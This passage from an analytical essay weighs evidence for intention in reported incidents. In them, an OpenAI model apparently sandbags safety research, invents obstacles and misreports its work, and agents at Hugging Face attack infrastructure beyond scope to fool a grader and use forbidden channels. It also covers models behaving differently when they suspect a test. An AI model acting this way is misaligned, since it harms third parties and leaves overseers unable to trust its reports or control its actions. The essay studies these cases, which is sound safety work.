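Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers excluded runs with ethical doubts, which points towards a more specific explanation. But the doubts may have caused the poor work, or something else may have caused both, such as a habit of treating certain words as signs of danger. The excluded runs may also have involved the most suspicious-looking requests, in which case the exclusion removed those requests as well as the doubts.

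People who read the study disagreed about Astra's motive. The blogger thezvi thinks silent sabotage of safety research may be the most fundamental kind of misalignment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that Astra seemed uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their rules, and that its behavior was unwanted but not very malicious. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would just say it didn't want to help. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, though it cannot rule out motives that do not appear in Astra's reasoning.

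A model that quietly avoids a task because it looks unethical is acting for a reason, even if it has no wider plan, so these explanations are not simply "deliberate" or "accidental". To learn more, researchers could use Ward and colleagues' idea of guaranteeing the outcome that Astra might be trying to bring about. Suppose they convinced Astra that the experiment would never run, whatever code it wrote. If Astra had been trying to prevent the experiment, it would no longer need to work badly. If it objected to taking part, or if the safety wording merely disrupted its work, the poor work would probably continue. Researchers could then try to distinguish these last two explanations by making it easy for Astra to decline openly. A model that objected might accept the offer, while one whose work was only disrupted would have no particular reason to.

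Even these results could be misleading. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until then, or the sentence may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Telling Astra that an experiment will never run could similarly change how suspicious the whole request looks.

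### Changed circumstances and persistence

How a system's behaviour changes with its circumstances is usually the best evidence for intention, because it shows what the behaviour depends on. List's account of control relies on the same kind of comparison. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in the test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The likelihood of an attack therefore depended on the setting, but this result does not identify the models' aim.

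Different tests can also give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the incident that gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed an attack on third parties in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Astra did this much less often when its instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

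*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* suggests that the 0% result may have arisen because models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol's did. The outside evaluators at Apollo Research thought this made their own tests of Astra less useful. If a model avoids an action only when it suspects a test, its good behaviour depends on the wrong circumstance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem by giving models contrasting beliefs to measure how much they seek reward.

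An agent that keeps trying different ways to get the same result also gives evidence of a goal. At Hugging Face, the agents tried to learn about the grader, alter the records it might read and replace the software they were supposed to attack. These efforts have little in common except that each might have made an impossible task look solved. Bennett requires this kind of unity before we attribute a goal to an animal.

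But the persistence came partly from the group. One agent often took over when another stopped, and an agent might join a project because others were already working on it, without asking how it would help. We can therefore be more confident that the group's activity was directed at fooling the grader than that every member had this aim. Inventing obstacles, abandoning solutions and narrowing a task all reduce the help Astra gives. Astra could have a goal of withholding help, but a general tendency to be overcautious would also produce all three behaviors.

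### What agents write before and after they act

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can be better evidence of intention than a later explanation, because it may also guide what the model does. One agent at Hugging Face acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned that the task was impossible and others were attacking. It concluded, "We should continue," and did so. The agent evidently did not join by mistake or because it misunderstood what the test allowed.

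Even so, someone has to find and interpret such passages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the copies they used had misled them.

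If the reasoning doesn't mention an intention, that is much weaker evidence that there was none. Most of Astra's underperformance occurred without an explicit decision to withhold help. Astra is also better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning shows. In one set of tests with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions to change how it reasoned in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These tests show that Astra can alter its reasoning when asked, but not that it did so to hide underperformance. Still, innocent-looking reasoning is less reliable evidence when a model can alter it more easily.

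A system's later account of itself is usually the weakest of these kinds of evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model from the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Even if they had been able to run it again, Anscombe's question "Why?" would have been much less useful, because a new copy would have had to rely on the old records. Models in the prefill experiments were also unreliable at telling which outputs were theirs.

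AI agents' reports on their own work have not clearly become more reliable with newer models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says OpenAI cancelled the model's release partly because it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. A false report may still be useful evidence if it fits a pattern. For example, when Astra blames a failure on an obstacle it created, an account of its aims must also explain that report.

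### Explaining the agents and holding developers responsible

Describing the agents as having intentions explains some of what happened at Hugging Face. If we say that they wanted to fool a grader, we can understand why they chose that company and why one of the coordinators lost interest, which a list of their commands would not tell us. It also helps us predict that an agent may look for another route if its developers block only the one it used last time. In July, the blogger thezvi made this argument in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* about another OpenAI model, which had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and had also got around restrictions to complete its tasks. Monitoring such a model may catch individual attempts, but thezvi thinks it leaves the underlying problem unsolved.

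The objection is that words like "rogue" and "escaped" draw attention to the agents and away from the people who set them to work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test with many impossible tasks and let some of them run for days. It ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers and did not switch on its monitors for agents' reasoning. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and said that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough.

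Attributing intentions to an AI system may affect whom people blame. In the experiment on AI and financial losses described earlier, participants blamed a system that chose harmful means on its own more than they blamed its user. But people can hold one responsible without holding the other less responsible. An employer who gives staff impossible targets, rewards cheating and leaves the accounts unchecked can be responsible for a fraud that an employee commits deliberately, because the employer should have guarded against such intentions. Developers can likewise be responsible for what an agent intended, whether or not the agent itself can deserve blame.

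OpenAI described dangerous actions "that no human directed", but also wrote that the incident should never have happened and listed its own failures. It has since begun training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible, which makes sense only if the agents' aims were part of the problem. It has also required closer monitoring, which addresses OpenAI's own part in the incident.

Whether the developers should have foreseen the attack is separate from whether the agents intended it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with the breakdown in early July did not know how significant these incidents were and allowed the tests to resume. The attack surprised them partly because information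 that others in the company had did not reach them.
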